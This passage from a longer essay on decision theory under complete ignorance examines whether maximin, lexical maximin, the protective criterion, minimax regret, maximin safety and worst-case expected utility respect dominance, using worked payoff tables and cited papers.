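Two of their axioms are enough to produce the bad verdict. The first is that adding an outcome worse than everything in a set makes the set worse, so {2} is better than {1, 2}. The second is that if one set is better than another, it stays better when both gain the same new outcome, provided that outcome is no better than any already in either set. Adding 0 to both sets therefore makes {0, 2} better than {0, 1, 2}. Both axioms are plausible for someone who knows only the sets, because the 1 then seems to dilute the 2. In the table above, however, b has a 1 where the other option has a 0.

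Someone who knows only the set of outcomes each act can lead to can't be expected to respect dominance. *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance* (Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis, 2010) gives an example that we can illustrate with one act that yields 4 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another that yields 3 and 1. The first act strictly dominates the second. But if we know only that the first leads to 4 or 2 and the second to 3 or 1, the second might yield 3 when the first yields 2, so we can't compare the acts state by state. Pattanaik and Peleg concede that their formulation loses such information. In their own example, the rows (0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 2) both become {0, 2}.

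A chooser under severe uncertainty has the full table, and she has no good reason to ignore that information and choose the worse act as a result.

### The price of ignoring repeated states

It would be good to have a rule that excludes weakly dominated acts and doesn't depend on how the modeller divides the states. Three rows show what stands in the way:

x = (0, 0, 2), y = (2, 2, 0), z = (0, 2, 2).

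Suppose a rule ranks all acts in a single order, ignores labels, and satisfies Duplication of States, so that duplicating a column makes no difference. The rule must be indifferent between (0, 2) and (2, 0), because exchanging the two states turns each act into the other. Splitting the first state in two turns these acts into x = (0, 0, 2) and y = (2, 2, 0), so the rule must also be indifferent between x and y. Exchanging the first and third states turns y into z = (0, 2, 2) and z into y, so the rule must be indifferent between y and z. It therefore ranks x and z equally, although z weakly dominates x.

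Maskin restates a stronger theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. They add the condition that if a rule permits an act, it also permits any act whose payoff is at least as high in every state. Under all these conditions, only an act's best and worst payoffs can affect its rank. The version by value can also use the payoffs in between only because it fails the added condition.

So a rule that ignores labels cannot satisfy both weak dominance and Duplication of States while using a single order. Maximin and the by-value version of lexical maximin permit some weakly dominated acts. The by-rank version respects weak dominance but violates Duplication of States. The remaining option is to drop the single order.

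### The protective criterion

In *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*, Barberà and Jackson (1988) compare these three rules. The protective criterion sets aside the states in which two acts have the same payoff and applies maximin to the rest. If b weakly dominates a, then b has the higher payoff in every remaining state, so with finitely many states its worst remaining payoff is higher and b ranks above a. Splitting a state does not change the ranking, because it adds no new payoffs to the comparison.

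Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, illustrate the difference from leximin with the rows v = (30, 60, 10, 50) and w = (30, 10, 70, 10). The two versions of leximin rank this pair differently.

| Rule | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 10 with 10 | Tie |
| Lexical maximin by rank | 10, 30, 50, 60 with 10, 10, 30, 70 | v |
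| Lexical maximin by value | 10, 30, 50, 60 with 10, 30, 70 | w |
| Protective criterion | 10 with 10, leaving out the first state | Tie |

The protective criterion has its virtues, but its indifference relation is intransitive. It is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, but it ranks z above x because the two differ only in the second state. Given only x and y, it permits both. Adding z makes it exclude x but keep y, which violates the axiom of Independence of Irrelevant Actions. This violation seems logically tolerable to me only if one already accepts weak dominance. In that case it is hard to object to, because the addition of z is a good reason to drop x but no reason to drop y.

 

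Fortemps and Pirlot (2004), in *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin*, show that others proposed the same rule independently, including F. A. Behringer, under the name "no reason for regret". In Behringer's terms, a is better than b if a yields more than b in some state j and, in every state where a yields less than b, a still yields more than b does in j. (This is unrelated to minimax regret.) They also point out that the rule's strict preferences are transitive. Every finite menu therefore contains an act to which the rule prefers no other.

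They motivate the refinements with a problem in which five workers must share out five tasks, and each has rated every task from 0 to 1. One assignment gives the workers satisfactions of (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6). No assignment does better for the least satisfied worker, so maximin permits this one. But a second assignment gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7), which is better for two workers and worse for none. A third gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6). Lexical maximin by rank chooses the third over the second because, when each is sorted, they differ only in their highest entry, which is 0.8 in the third and 0.7 in the second. The protective criterion ties the two, because among the workers whose satisfaction differs between them, the lowest satisfaction is 0.6 in both.

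The objection about splitting does not apply when the columns are people. Nobody can turn one worker into two by redrawing the table, and it matters how many workers are badly off. The rank-based version is therefore easier to defend as a rule for sharing than as a rule for choosing under uncertainty.

### Maskin's characterisation

Maskin uses this correspondence, treating each state as a person and each payoff as that person's welfare, to apply a social choice theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers. His conditions require a rule to rank acts in a single order, exclude every weakly dominated act, ignore labels and any state in which all acts have the same payoff, and use only the order of the payoffs in the table. If payoffs can take infinitely many levels, the only rules that meet all these conditions are lexical maximin by rank and its mirror image, lexical maximax, which starts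 from the best payoff and works down.

The two-state acts (1, 4) and (2, 3) show why so few rules meet the conditions. Since only the order of the payoffs counts, a rule must settle every choice with this pattern in the same way, including (1, 1000) against (1.1, 1.2). It can't be indifferent, because it would then rank (1, 4) level with both (2, 3) and (2.5, 3.5), although (2.5, 3.5) dominates (2, 3). So it must either always choose the act with the better worst case or always choose the act with the better best case. To rule out the second kind of rule, Maskin adds "weak pessimism", which requires the rule, in at least one table, to permit an act whose best payoff is lower than that of some act it excludes.

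The conditions so far single out lexical maximin only if there are many payoff levels. Suppose payoffs can only be 1, 2 or 3, and a rule follows lexical maximin except that it ranks (1, 3, 3) above (2, 2, 2), even when we add states in which both acts have the same payoff. Maskin shows that this rule satisfies every condition so far. He excludes it with a weakened form of Duplication of States, which covers only tables in which no two acts share a payoff. Merging the last two states leaves (1, 3) against (2, 2), and the rule now ranks (2, 2) higher, which violates the weakened condition. Lexical maximin satisfies this condition because acts that share no payoff have different worst payoffs, so it ranks them by their worst payoffs alone, which merging does not change.

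Maskin's theorem can't independently support the claim that lexical maximin respects weak dominance, since he assumes weak dominance from the start. It does show how few rules remain once one makes that assumption and ignores the size of payoff differences. The theorem doesn't support the version by value, which violates both the weak dominance condition and the condition about states where all acts yield the same payoff. By value, (1, 1) beats (0, 2), but adding a third state in which both acts yield 0 reverses the ranking, because the comparison is then between {0, 1} and {0, 2}.

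### Infinitely many states

Mosquera and colleagues say that "technical difficulties arise" in defining lexical maximin for their general setting, and they assess it only for finitely many states. A few invented examples show how serious the difficulties are.

A row with infinitely many entries may have no lowest payoff. The natural substitute for the k-th lowest payoff is the greatest number x such that the act's payoff is below x in fewer than k states. For k = 1 this is the infimum. Suppose act a has payoff 1/n in state n and act b has payoff 2/n. Neither act has a payoff below 0, but both have payoffs below any given positive number in infinitely many states. The substitute is therefore 0 for every k in both rows, so the version by rank permits a, although b strictly dominates it. The protective criterion, with infima in place of minima, also ties the two acts.

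The version by rank at least never requires a dominated act in such tables. If b yields no less than a in every state, then b falls below any given number in no more states than a does, so b's payoff is no lower than a's at any rank. If a strictly dominating act attains its worst payoff, the first comparison excludes the dominated act, as under maximin. But the rule can permit a weakly dominated act, even when both acts attain their worst payoffs. Suppose both yield 0 in even-numbered states, while in odd-numbered states a yields 1 and b yields 1,000. The infinitely many zeros fill every rank, so the rule never compares 1 with 1,000.

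For the version by value, we have to decide what to delete when an act only approaches its worst value. The literal answer is nothing, since the act has that value in no state. Consider these two acts:

| | State n, for n = 1, 2, 3, … | One further state |
|---|---|---|
| Act a | 0 | 5 |
| Act b | 1/n | 6 |

Both infima are 0. Act a attains its infimum, so the rule deletes all the numbered states from a's row and leaves 5. Act b never attains its infimum, so its row is unchanged and its infimum is still 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the rule requires a, even though b has a higher payoff in every state. This is the most serious failure so far, because maximin and the rank-based version would have permitted both acts.

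A different convention would avoid this by ranking an act that only approaches a shared infimum above one that attains it. Then b wins. This convention can never favour a strictly dominated act, because if the dominating act attained the shared infimum, the dominated act would have to fall below it. But the convention still doesn't separate 1/n from 2/n, or (0, 0, 2) from (0, 1, 2).

Sorting and counting give equivalent definitions of the rank version of lexical maximin on finite tables, but they can disagree on infinite ones. Blume and colleagues use counting to define the rule for rows of finite length. On their definition, one act is better than another if it has some payoff in fewer states and both acts have each lower payoff equally often. Suppose that a pays 1/(n + 1) in state n and b pays 1/n. Every payoff below 1 then occurs equally often in both rows, and 1 occurs only in b's, so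 the counting definition ranks a higher even though b strictly dominates it. In a finite row, an extra 1 would have to replace a higher payoff, but an infinite row can include it without losing any other payoff.

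## Minimax regret and the effect of the menu

Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, whether two acts tie depends on what else is on the menu, because regret is the shortfall from the best payoff available in each state. When the menu has only two acts, minimax regret respects dominance better than maximin does. Adding a third act can remove this advantage, even if the rule would never permit choosing that act.

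### Two acts

Suppose the menu contains only a and b, and b strictly dominates a. Then b has the best payoff in every state, so its regret is always zero. Act a has positive regret in every state, so its largest regret is positive and minimax regret excludes it. If there are infinitely many states, "largest regret" means the supremum, the smallest number that no regret exceeds. The supremum for a is still positive, because a has positive regret in at least one state.

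In the arctangent example of Mosquera and colleagues, maximin permits both act 1 and act 2, but minimax regret requires act 2. Act 1 has a regret of π/4 (about 0.785) in states 1 and 2 and less in all the others, while act 2 has none in any state. The advantage of act 2 shrinks toward zero as the state number grows, but minimax regret depends only on each act's largest regret.

The proof needs only one state in which the dominating act is strictly better, so it also covers weak dominance. If the menu is (1, 2) and (1, 3), the largest regret is 1 for the first act and 0 for the second, so the rule requires the second. The result also holds when losses are unbounded. If a yields −n in state n and b yields −n + 1, maximin ties them at minus infinity, but their largest regrets are 1 and 0, so minimax regret requires b. On a two-act menu, minimax regret therefore excludes every weakly dominated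 act, however many states there are. Lexical maximin by rank guarantees this only for finitely many states.

The same reasoning applies to a longer menu if one act on it is best in every state. Minimax regret therefore requires choosing the highest-numbered act from any finite set of the arctangent acts, whereas maximin permits choosing any of them.

### What a third act can do

Let the menu be (0, 0), (0, 1) and (2, −5).

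| | State 1 | State 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Act b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Act c | 2 | −5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Without c, the rule requires b, which weakly dominates a. Adding c raises the best payoff in state 1 from 0 to 2, so a and b each have a regret of 2 in that state. This is the maximum regret for both acts, so the difference between them in state 2 no longer affects the choice. The rule now permits both a and b but excludes c, so the only effect of adding c is to make a permissible.

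Strict dominance can fail in the same way when there are infinitely many states. In an example with states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, act A yields 0 in every state. Act B yields 1 in state 0 and 1/n in every later state n, so it strictly dominates A. Act C yields −10 in state 0 and 1 in every other state.

| | Payoff in state 0 | Payoff in state n ≥ 1 | Regret in state 0 | Regret in state n ≥ 1 | Largest regret |
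|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Act B | 1 | 1/n | 0 | 1 − 1/n | 1 |
| Act C | −10 | 1 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

If only A and B are available, A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 0. If C is added, B's regret approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. The supremum is still 1, so A and B tie and the rule permits A.

When minimax regret permits a dominated act, it still limits how much the chooser can lose by taking it. Let R be the smallest maximum regret of any act on the menu. A permitted act is never more than R short of the best payoff in any state, so it is never more than R short of the act that dominates it. Maximin sets no such limit. But R depends on the menu and can be large. If C paid 1,000 in the numbered states and B paid 1,000 in state 0, A and B would tie with a maximum regret of 1,000, and someone who took A could end up 1,000 worse off than with B.

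On the full integer menu of the arctangent example, minimax regret does no better than maximin. In every state, some act has a payoff as close to π/2 as one likes, while each act's payoffs fall towards −π/2 as the state varies. Every act has a largest regret of π, so the rule permits them all. As with maximin, the full menu isn't a fair test, because discarding every dominated act would leave nothing to choose. *Bridging Utility Maximization and Regret Minimization* (2014) avoids this problem by defining its procedure to discard an act only if an undominated act dominates it. Every act on the integer menu is dominated, so none is discarded.

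### When the dominating act attains its largest regret

The best payoff on the menu cancels when we subtract one act's regret from another's in the same state:

r(a, ω) − r(b, ω) = u(b, ω) − u(a, ω).

So if b strictly dominates a, then a has more regret than b in every state, whatever else is on the menu. If b's regret is largest in some state ω\*, then a has even more regret in ω\*, so a's largest regret is higher than b's and the rule excludes a. Minimax regret therefore respects strict dominance whenever the dominating act's regret has a maximum. This argument doesn't apply to the table above, because B's regret has no maximum there.

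With finitely many states, every act attains its largest regret. With infinitely many, every act still does if the menu is finite, the state space is compact and payoffs vary continuously with the state, because regrets then vary continuously too. An infinite menu needs a separate check, because the best available payoff can change discontinuously with the state even if each act's payoff varies continuously.

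The identity also shows that no third act can make the rule prefer a dominated act to its dominator. If b weakly dominates a, then b's largest regret is no higher than a's, so adding acts to the menu can at worst make the two tie. So if the rule permits only one act, nothing on the menu weakly dominates it. When several acts tie, a permitted act may be dominated, as *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) warns about statistical procedures for choosing a treatment. On a finite menu, the remedy is the same as for maximin, which is to choose an undominated act from those permitted. *The Impatient May Use Limited Optimism to Minimize Regret* (2018) proves that undominated strategies that minimise regret also exist in a class of games in which later payoffs count for less.

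Minimax regret can permit a uniformly dominated act only if regrets are unbounded. If b beats a by at least ε in every state and b's largest regret is finite, then a's largest regret is at least ε higher, so the rule excludes a. If every act on the menu has unbounded regret, the rule permits them all. This can happen in applied work. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* compares treatments by a quantile of their outcomes, such as the median, and finds cases in which every treatment rule is optimal because outcomes can be any non-negative number.

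### Which additions to the menu matter

Adding an act that is dominated by one already on the menu never changes the regret of the existing acts. The dominating act pays at least as much in every state, so the best payoff in each state stays the same. Gulko and Leung (2018), in *Maximin Safety*, call this property independence of dominated alternatives. They suggest that someone deciding whether to spend $10 on one lottery ticket or two shouldn't change her mind when she notices that she could also burn the money.

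An act can leave the other acts' regrets unchanged even if it isn't dominated. Neither millet nor maize dominates the farmer's grass, but grass isn't the best crop in any season, so removing it from the menu doesn't change the other crops' regrets. Adding an act changes the other regrets only if it sets a new best payoff in some state. Suppose the farmer hears of a sorghum that pays 9 in a dry season and 0 in the others.

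| | Dry | Normal | Wet | Largest regret without sorghum | Largest regret with sorghum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Millet | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Maize | 2 | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Sorghum | 9 | 0 | 0 | – | 9 |

Before sorghum was an option, the farmer was going to sow maize. Once sorghum is added, under minimax regret she should sow millet instead, even though sorghum has the largest regret of the four options and nothing about maize, millet or the weather has changed.

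This breaks the axiom of Independence of Irrelevant Actions, the only one of Mosquera and colleagues' nine axioms for maximin that minimax regret breaks on finite tables. Whether this is a fault depends partly on what the chooser wants. If she cares about how far she falls short of the best she could have had, sorghum matters because it raises that best in a dry season. But the result also depends on which crops are listed. A seed merchant who wants to sell millet can sway her by displaying sorghum he never expects to sell, though not by displaying a crop that is worse than millet in every season.

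*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) points out that choices from pairs can also be cyclic. Suppose three acts have the payoffs P = (0, 1, 2), Q = (1, 2, 0) and R = (2, 0, 1). From P and R, the rule requires R, because the maximum regret is 2 for P and only 1 for R. For the same reason, it requires Q when the choice is between Q and R, and P when the choice is between P and Q.

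The circle matters for dominance if she meets the acts one pair at a time. Suppose she holds P and is offered R for it, then Q for R, and finally, for Q, a version of P that yields 0.1 less in every state. She follows the rule at each step and accepts all three swaps. (In the last one, her maximum regret is 1.9 if she keeps Q and 1.1 if she swaps.) She ends up with an act that her original one strictly dominates, although she never chose a dominated act from any pair. If she had seen all four acts together, the rule would have excluded the worse version of P.

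Gulko and Leung's rule, maximin safety, depends on the worst payoff on the menu in each state, whereas minimax regret depends on the best. They define an act's safety in a state as its payoff minus that worst payoff, and the rule chooses an act whose smallest safety is largest. Adding a dominated act to the menu can't raise the best payoff in any state, but it can lower the worst. In one of their examples, a buyer compares two cameras whose payoffs depend on whether she goes on safari or to the World Cup.

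| | Safari | World Cup | Smallest safety without decoy | Smallest safety with decoy | Largest regret, with or without decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel camera | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sports camera | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Decoy | 3 | 3 | – | 0 | 3 |

The decoy is an obsolete camera that the travel camera strictly dominates. Adding it breaks the tie in favour of the travel camera under maximin safety but has no effect under minimax regret. A decoy can also reverse a strict choice. Given (9, 2, 6), (5, 3, 7) and (4, 8, 8), maximin safety requires the second act. When (1, 5, 6) is added to the menu, the rule instead requires the third act, which strictly dominates the added one.

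Adding a worse option to a menu can change how people choose among the original options. In an experiment that Gulko and Leung describe, 36% of 106 people chose a good pen over $6 in cash. When the experimenters offered another 115 people an uglier pen as well, 46% took the good pen and only 2% the ugly one. Maximin safety can account for this kind of shift, unlike minimax regret.

The case for maximin safety as advice is weaker. Gulko and Leung characterise it by changing one axiom in Jörg Stoye's characterisation of minimax regret. Stoye lets the chooser ignore added acts that are never strictly best. Gulko and Leung replace "best" with "worst", and consider the two rules about equally reasonable. Their most persuasive example is a group of hunters running from a bear, each of whom needs only to outrun the slowest. But a hunter survives because someone else actually runs slowly, not because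 he could have run slowly himself. Maximin safety also does worse than minimax regret on dominance. It permits both (1, 2) and (1, 3) in a choice between them, and it permits act 1 alongside act 2 in the arctangent example, because act 2's margin over the worst available payoff shrinks towards zero.

Klaus Nehring's *A Theory of Rational Choice under Ignorance* (2000) proposes an alternative to minimax regret that also depends on the menu, and defends that dependence. Nehring treats choice under ignorance as a bargain between the probability distributions that the chooser can't decide among. Under complete ignorance, this amounts to a bargain between the states. He adopts a solution from the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky, which compares the share of its greatest possible gain that each party gets, rather than absolute shortfalls. Suppose the menu is (10, 0), (0, 1) and (5,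 0.5). Minimax regret selects (10, 0), which is at most 1 short of the best payoff in either state. Nehring's rule selects (5, 0.5), which gives each state half of its greatest possible gain.

One argument for this trade-off is that multiplying the payoffs in a state by ten affects expected utility comparisons exactly as multiplying its odds by ten would, so someone who trusts no odds shouldn't choose based on the larger stakes. But the payoffs all belong to one person on one scale, and a possible loss of 5 seems a lot to risk to avoid a possible loss of 1.

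### Regret that the chooser never feels

So far, regret has been calculated by subtracting payoffs, whether or not the chooser ever learns what she missed. *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state* (Bonanno, 2021) instead makes regret depend on what she learns afterwards. She regrets an act only if this information shows that one particular alternative would have been at least as good in every state she still thinks possible, and better in at least one. If she learns only her own payoff, she cannot distinguish between states in which her act gives the same payoff.

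There is a good deal of evidence that people choose with this in mind. Bonanno describes an experiment by Larrick and Boles in which job recruits negotiated a signing bonus. Recruits were more willing to accept a low offer if accepting meant they would never learn what their best alternative was worth.

However, Bonanno's version can require a strictly dominated act when used as a rule of choice, even with two states. This happens in a constructed example where the chooser learns only her payoff.

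| | State 1 | State 2 | Largest regret, ordinary rule | Largest regret, Bonanno's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act a | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Act b | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Act c | 10 | −50 | 52 | 52 |

After b or c, her payoff reveals the state, so her regrets are the ordinary ones. After a, she gets 0 and doesn't learn which state she is in. She can't wish she had taken c, because c might have lost her 50. She knows b would have been better, but by 2 at most. Bonanno's rule therefore requires a, although b pays more in both states. The identity that kept the ordinary rule from requiring a dominated act no longer holds, because how much she learns now depends on which act she chooses. Anyone who defends a choice rule by appealing to regret therefore needs to say whether they mean the shortfall in payoff or the feeling, since the proofs about dominance are about the shortfall.

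### Choosing a policy when the data can't settle its effect

Ties under minimax regret need not involve dominance. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, consider a policy maker who must use noisy estimates from abroad to decide whether to adopt a new policy at home. In the simplest case, she has one estimate, Y, from one other country. Y is normally distributed around the policy's true effect there, μ, with standard deviation σ. The effect at home may differ from μ by up to k, which is larger the less alike the two countries are. Even if she knew μ exactly, she would know only that the effect at home lies between μ − k and μ + k, which econometricians call partial identification. When μ is within k of zero, the policy might help or harm, and she could not tell which, however much data she had.

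Her acts are decision rules, each of which maps every possible estimate to a share of the population to treat, from 0 to 1. A state consists of the effect abroad and the effect at home. The payoff is the expected share treated multiplied by the effect at home, so keeping the status quo always has a payoff of 0.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that in this model no decision rule weakly dominates any other. Suppose rule d′ dominated rule d. For any μ within k of zero, the policy helps people at home in one state and harms them in another, and the estimates have the same distribution in both. Each rule therefore treats the same share on average in both states. If d′ treats a larger average share than d, it does worse in the state where the policy harms people. If it treats a smaller share, it does worse in the state where the policy helps. The two rules must therefore treat the same average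 share at every μ between −k and k. Because normally distributed estimates have a property called completeness, this is possible only if the rules are the same for practically every estimate, in which case d′ doesn't dominate d.

The theorem covers absurd rules too, such as adopting the policy only if the estimate is terrible. Dominance would rule out far more rules if the policy maker had a noisy estimate of the effect at home itself. Samuel Karlin and Herman Rubin showed in 1956 that some cutoff rule then dominates any rule that doesn't simply adopt the policy when the estimate is above some cutoff.

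The result depends on the shape of the errors. Suppose instead that the error in the estimate is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that k is also 1. If the estimate is above 2, the policy must help at home, and if it is below −2, the policy must harm. A rule that treats everyone in the first case, nobody in the second and half the population otherwise dominates a rule that always treats half. Montiel Olea and colleagues extend their theorem to many other distributions but don't know exactly which ones it covers.

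Where the theorem holds, no procedure is dominated, so Wald's practice of discarding dominated procedures before applying any other criterion removes nothing. Every choice rule, even a bad one, respects dominance in these cases, so doing so doesn't count in any rule's favor.

Maximin requires the policy maker to keep the status quo, however encouraging the estimate. Never adopting the policy guarantees a payoff of 0. Any rule that sometimes adopts it has a negative expected payoff in some state where the policy does harm, because normally distributed errors can produce a favourable estimate in any state. Savage called this requirement to ignore the data ultra-pessimistic. Montiel Olea and colleagues add that maximin typically permits every rule if the status quo might also turn out arbitrarily badly.

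Minimax regret does use the data, but more than one rule is often optimal under it. Consider μ = 0, where the effect at home may be as high as k or as low as −k. If a rule treats a share p on average there, its regret is k(1 − p) when the effect is k and kp when the effect is −k. The larger of these is at least k/2, so no rule can have a maximum regret below k/2. If k is large enough relative to the noise, any rule that treats half on average at μ = 0 and never has a regret above k/2 elsewhere is optimal.

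A cutoff at zero fails that test when k is more than √(π/2)σ, or about 1.25σ. If μ is slightly below zero, the effect at home may still be nearly k, and a cutoff rule misses that benefit more than half the time. When k is this large, the extra misses raise regret by more than the slightly smaller effect lowers it, so regret rises above k/2. More gradual rules avoid this, and there are infinitely many of them. When k is below the threshold, the cutoff rule is essentially the only optimal rule.

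Montiel Olea and colleagues compare two of the gradual rules, which minimax regret ranks equally. Their numbers, based on an earlier study, give k = 18.75 and σ = 3.9 for the nearest country. Under the linear rule, the share treated rises in a straight line from 0% at an estimate of about −18.75 to 100% at about 18.75. Under the smooth rule, it follows a normal curve and never quite reaches 0% or 100%. At an estimate of 18.75, the linear rule treats practically everyone and the smooth rule about 90%.

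To choose between such rules, they propose profiled regret. The policy maker holds the effect abroad fixed, finds each rule's largest regret over the states with that effect, and repeats this for every possible effect. With their numbers, the formulas give roughly these values:

| True effect abroad | Linear rule | Smooth rule | Always treat half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
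| 20 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 19.4 |

All three rules have the same regret at zero, which is the worst case for the linear and smooth rules but the best case for the rule that always treats half. Because minimax regret considers only the worst case, it ranks the linear and smooth rules equally. Away from zero, the linear rule has the lowest profiled regret, and Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that it dominates the smooth rule in profiled regret for a wide range of values of k and σ. The linear rule also treats only part of the population less often than any other optimal rule in a broad class, which may matter to a government reluctant to decide by lot who receives a policy.

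Profiled regret is a compromise between minimax regret and dominance. It sorts the states into groups, takes the largest regret in each group and then looks for dominance between the resulting rows. If all the states are in one group, this is minimax regret. If each state is in its own group, it is ordinary weak dominance, which excludes nothing here. The answer can therefore depend on the grouping. Grouping states by the effect abroad is natural when there is one relevant country, but in other problems several quantities could reasonably define the groups, and Montiel Olea and colleagues leave the choice to the researcher's judgement.

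## Acts beaten by a coin flip or by another plan

On a finite table, none of the three rules permits a strictly dominated act if the act that dominates it is on the menu. But if dominance also covers mixtures or sequences of choices, violations can occur with only two states. A permitted act can lose in every state to a coin flip between two other acts, and a series of permitted choices can leave someone with less in every state than another series would have.

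### A coin flip between two excluded acts

In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare decision rules on a menu of three acts, shown in the first three rows below. The fourth row gives the expected payoffs of a mixture, which uses a chance device with known odds to choose an act. Here a fair coin selects the first act on heads and the second on tails.

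| | State 1 | State 2 | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second act | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third act | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only the three acts are available, maximin and lexical maximin require the third, because its worst payoff is 0.4 and the others' is 0. Minimax regret also requires it, because its largest regret is 0.6 and the others' is 1. But the coin flip is worth 0.5 in each state, so it strictly dominates the third act. All three rules would still require the third act if its payoff were only 0.01 in each state, because its worst payoff would still be above 0 and its largest regret would be 0.99, which is still below 1.

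The problem disappears when the coin flip is on the menu, because all three rules then require it. It also disappears for any finite table if the menu includes every mixture of the table's acts. Each mixture then has its own row, like any other act, so the earlier proofs show that the rules exclude any act it strictly dominates. Adding mixtures doesn't change the other acts' regrets, because an average of the payoffs in a state can't exceed the best of them.

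### Whether a missing mixture matters

Almost anyone who can take either of the first two acts can also toss a coin to decide between them. Howard Raiffa made this point in 1961 about bets on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black. Someone who calls red on heads and black on tails has an even chance of being right, whatever the mix. On this view, the third act looks good only because the list of options leaves out the coin toss.

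Sometimes, though, the coin flip is unavailable. The law might forbid a hospital to allocate a treatment by lot, for example. The argument by cases for dominance then does not apply, because no available act yields more than 0.4 in both states. If the chooser gives up the third act for either of the others, she may get nothing.

Even without a coin, no probability for state 1 makes the third act best, because the better of the first two acts always has an expected payoff of at least 0.5. A critic might conclude that the third act is a poor choice. But which of the first two acts is better depends on the probability of state 1, and the decision maker trusts no value for it. She can know that at least one of them is better than the third act without knowing which.

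A more radical reply is that even an available coin flip doesn't dominate the third act. A state should determine every act's payoff, and the coin flip's payoff depends on how the coin lands. If we make the coin's outcome part of the state, the payoff table has four columns.

| | State 1, heads | State 1, tails | State 2, heads | State 2, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
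| Third act | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin flip now yields less than the third act in two columns, so it no longer dominates it. In this table, all three rules require the third act even when the coin flip is available.

The reply is formally correct, but it discards the coin's odds, which the chooser trusts even though she has no probabilities for states 1 and 2. If she treated every chance device like an unknown season, maximin would require her to choose a certain 0.01 over a 99% chance of 1.

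Still, the four columns show that the coin flip is worth 0.5 only under two conditions. First, she must abide by the result. Once the coin has landed, she holds one of the first two acts, whose worst payoff is 0, so if she could still change her mind, she would swap it for the third act under maximin. Second, the coin must be independent of the state. An opponent who saw the coin land before selecting the state could hold her to 0. So the complaint seems fair only against someone who ignores a coin that she could toss and would obey.

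### Worst-case expected utility

Worst-case expected utility, also called Γ-maximin, uses probabilities where the chooser trusts them and the worst case elsewhere. She starts with P, the set of probability distributions she can't rule out, and chooses an act whose lowest expected utility across P is highest. In symbols, she chooses an act a that maximises the minimum, over all p in P, of Σ p(ω)u(a, ω), where the sum runs over the states ω.

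If the set contains every distribution, this rule is maximin, because an act's expected utility is lowest when all the probability is on its worst state. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. For the four-column table, she can use the set of every distribution in which the coin is fair and independent of the state. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5 under all of them, so the rule requires it if it is available.

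Given a set of probability distributions, an act can be ruled out even if no other act dominates it state by state. *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules Under Severe Uncertainty* (Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes, 2024) gives an example with three states. In every distribution in the set, the third state has a probability of at most 0.3 and is no more likely than the first. One act has utilities (2, 7, 4) across the three states and another has (1, 2, 6). Neither dominates the other, but the first act's expected utility is at least 0.1 higher under every distribution in the set.

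Worst-case expected utility respects this wider kind of dominance only if the set of distributions is closed, which means roughly that it includes its boundary. Schervish and colleagues' three acts show why. Suppose the probability of state 1 is more than 0.4 and at most 0.75. The first act's expected utility equals that probability, so it beats the third act under every distribution in the set. But both acts have an infimum of 0.4, so they tie under the worst-case rule. This is the earlier problem of a worst case that is approached but not attained, and it can arise with only two states because there are infinitely many distributions over them.

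### A sure loss after an announcement

In a single choice, if the set of distributions is closed, worst-case expected utility never permits an act that another available act beats under every distribution in the set. This guarantee can fail when the chooser learns something between two choices, as in this constructed example.

An agent is offered a bet on a fair coin that wins her 1 on heads and loses her 0.8 on tails. Its expected utility is 0.1, so she accepts. She knows only that the probability of another event, independent of the coin, is between 0.01 and 0.99. Before she sees the coin, she learns whether the result matches the event. Heads matches if the event occurs, and tails matches if it doesn't. She may then pay 0.5 to cancel the bet.

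Let q be the probability of the event. The coin lands heads and the event occurs with probability q/2, and the coin lands tails and the event fails to occur with probability (1 − q)/2. A match therefore has a probability of 1/2, and given a match, the probability of heads is q. Given a mismatch, it is 1 − q. Her probability for heads was exactly 0.5 before the announcement, and either answer spreads it over the whole range from 0.01 to 0.99. The lowest expected utility of keeping the bet is now

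0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 0.8 = −0.782.

Since cancelling leaves her at −0.5, she cancels after either answer and ends with −0.5 in all four combinations of coin and event. If she had declined the bet, she would have had 0.

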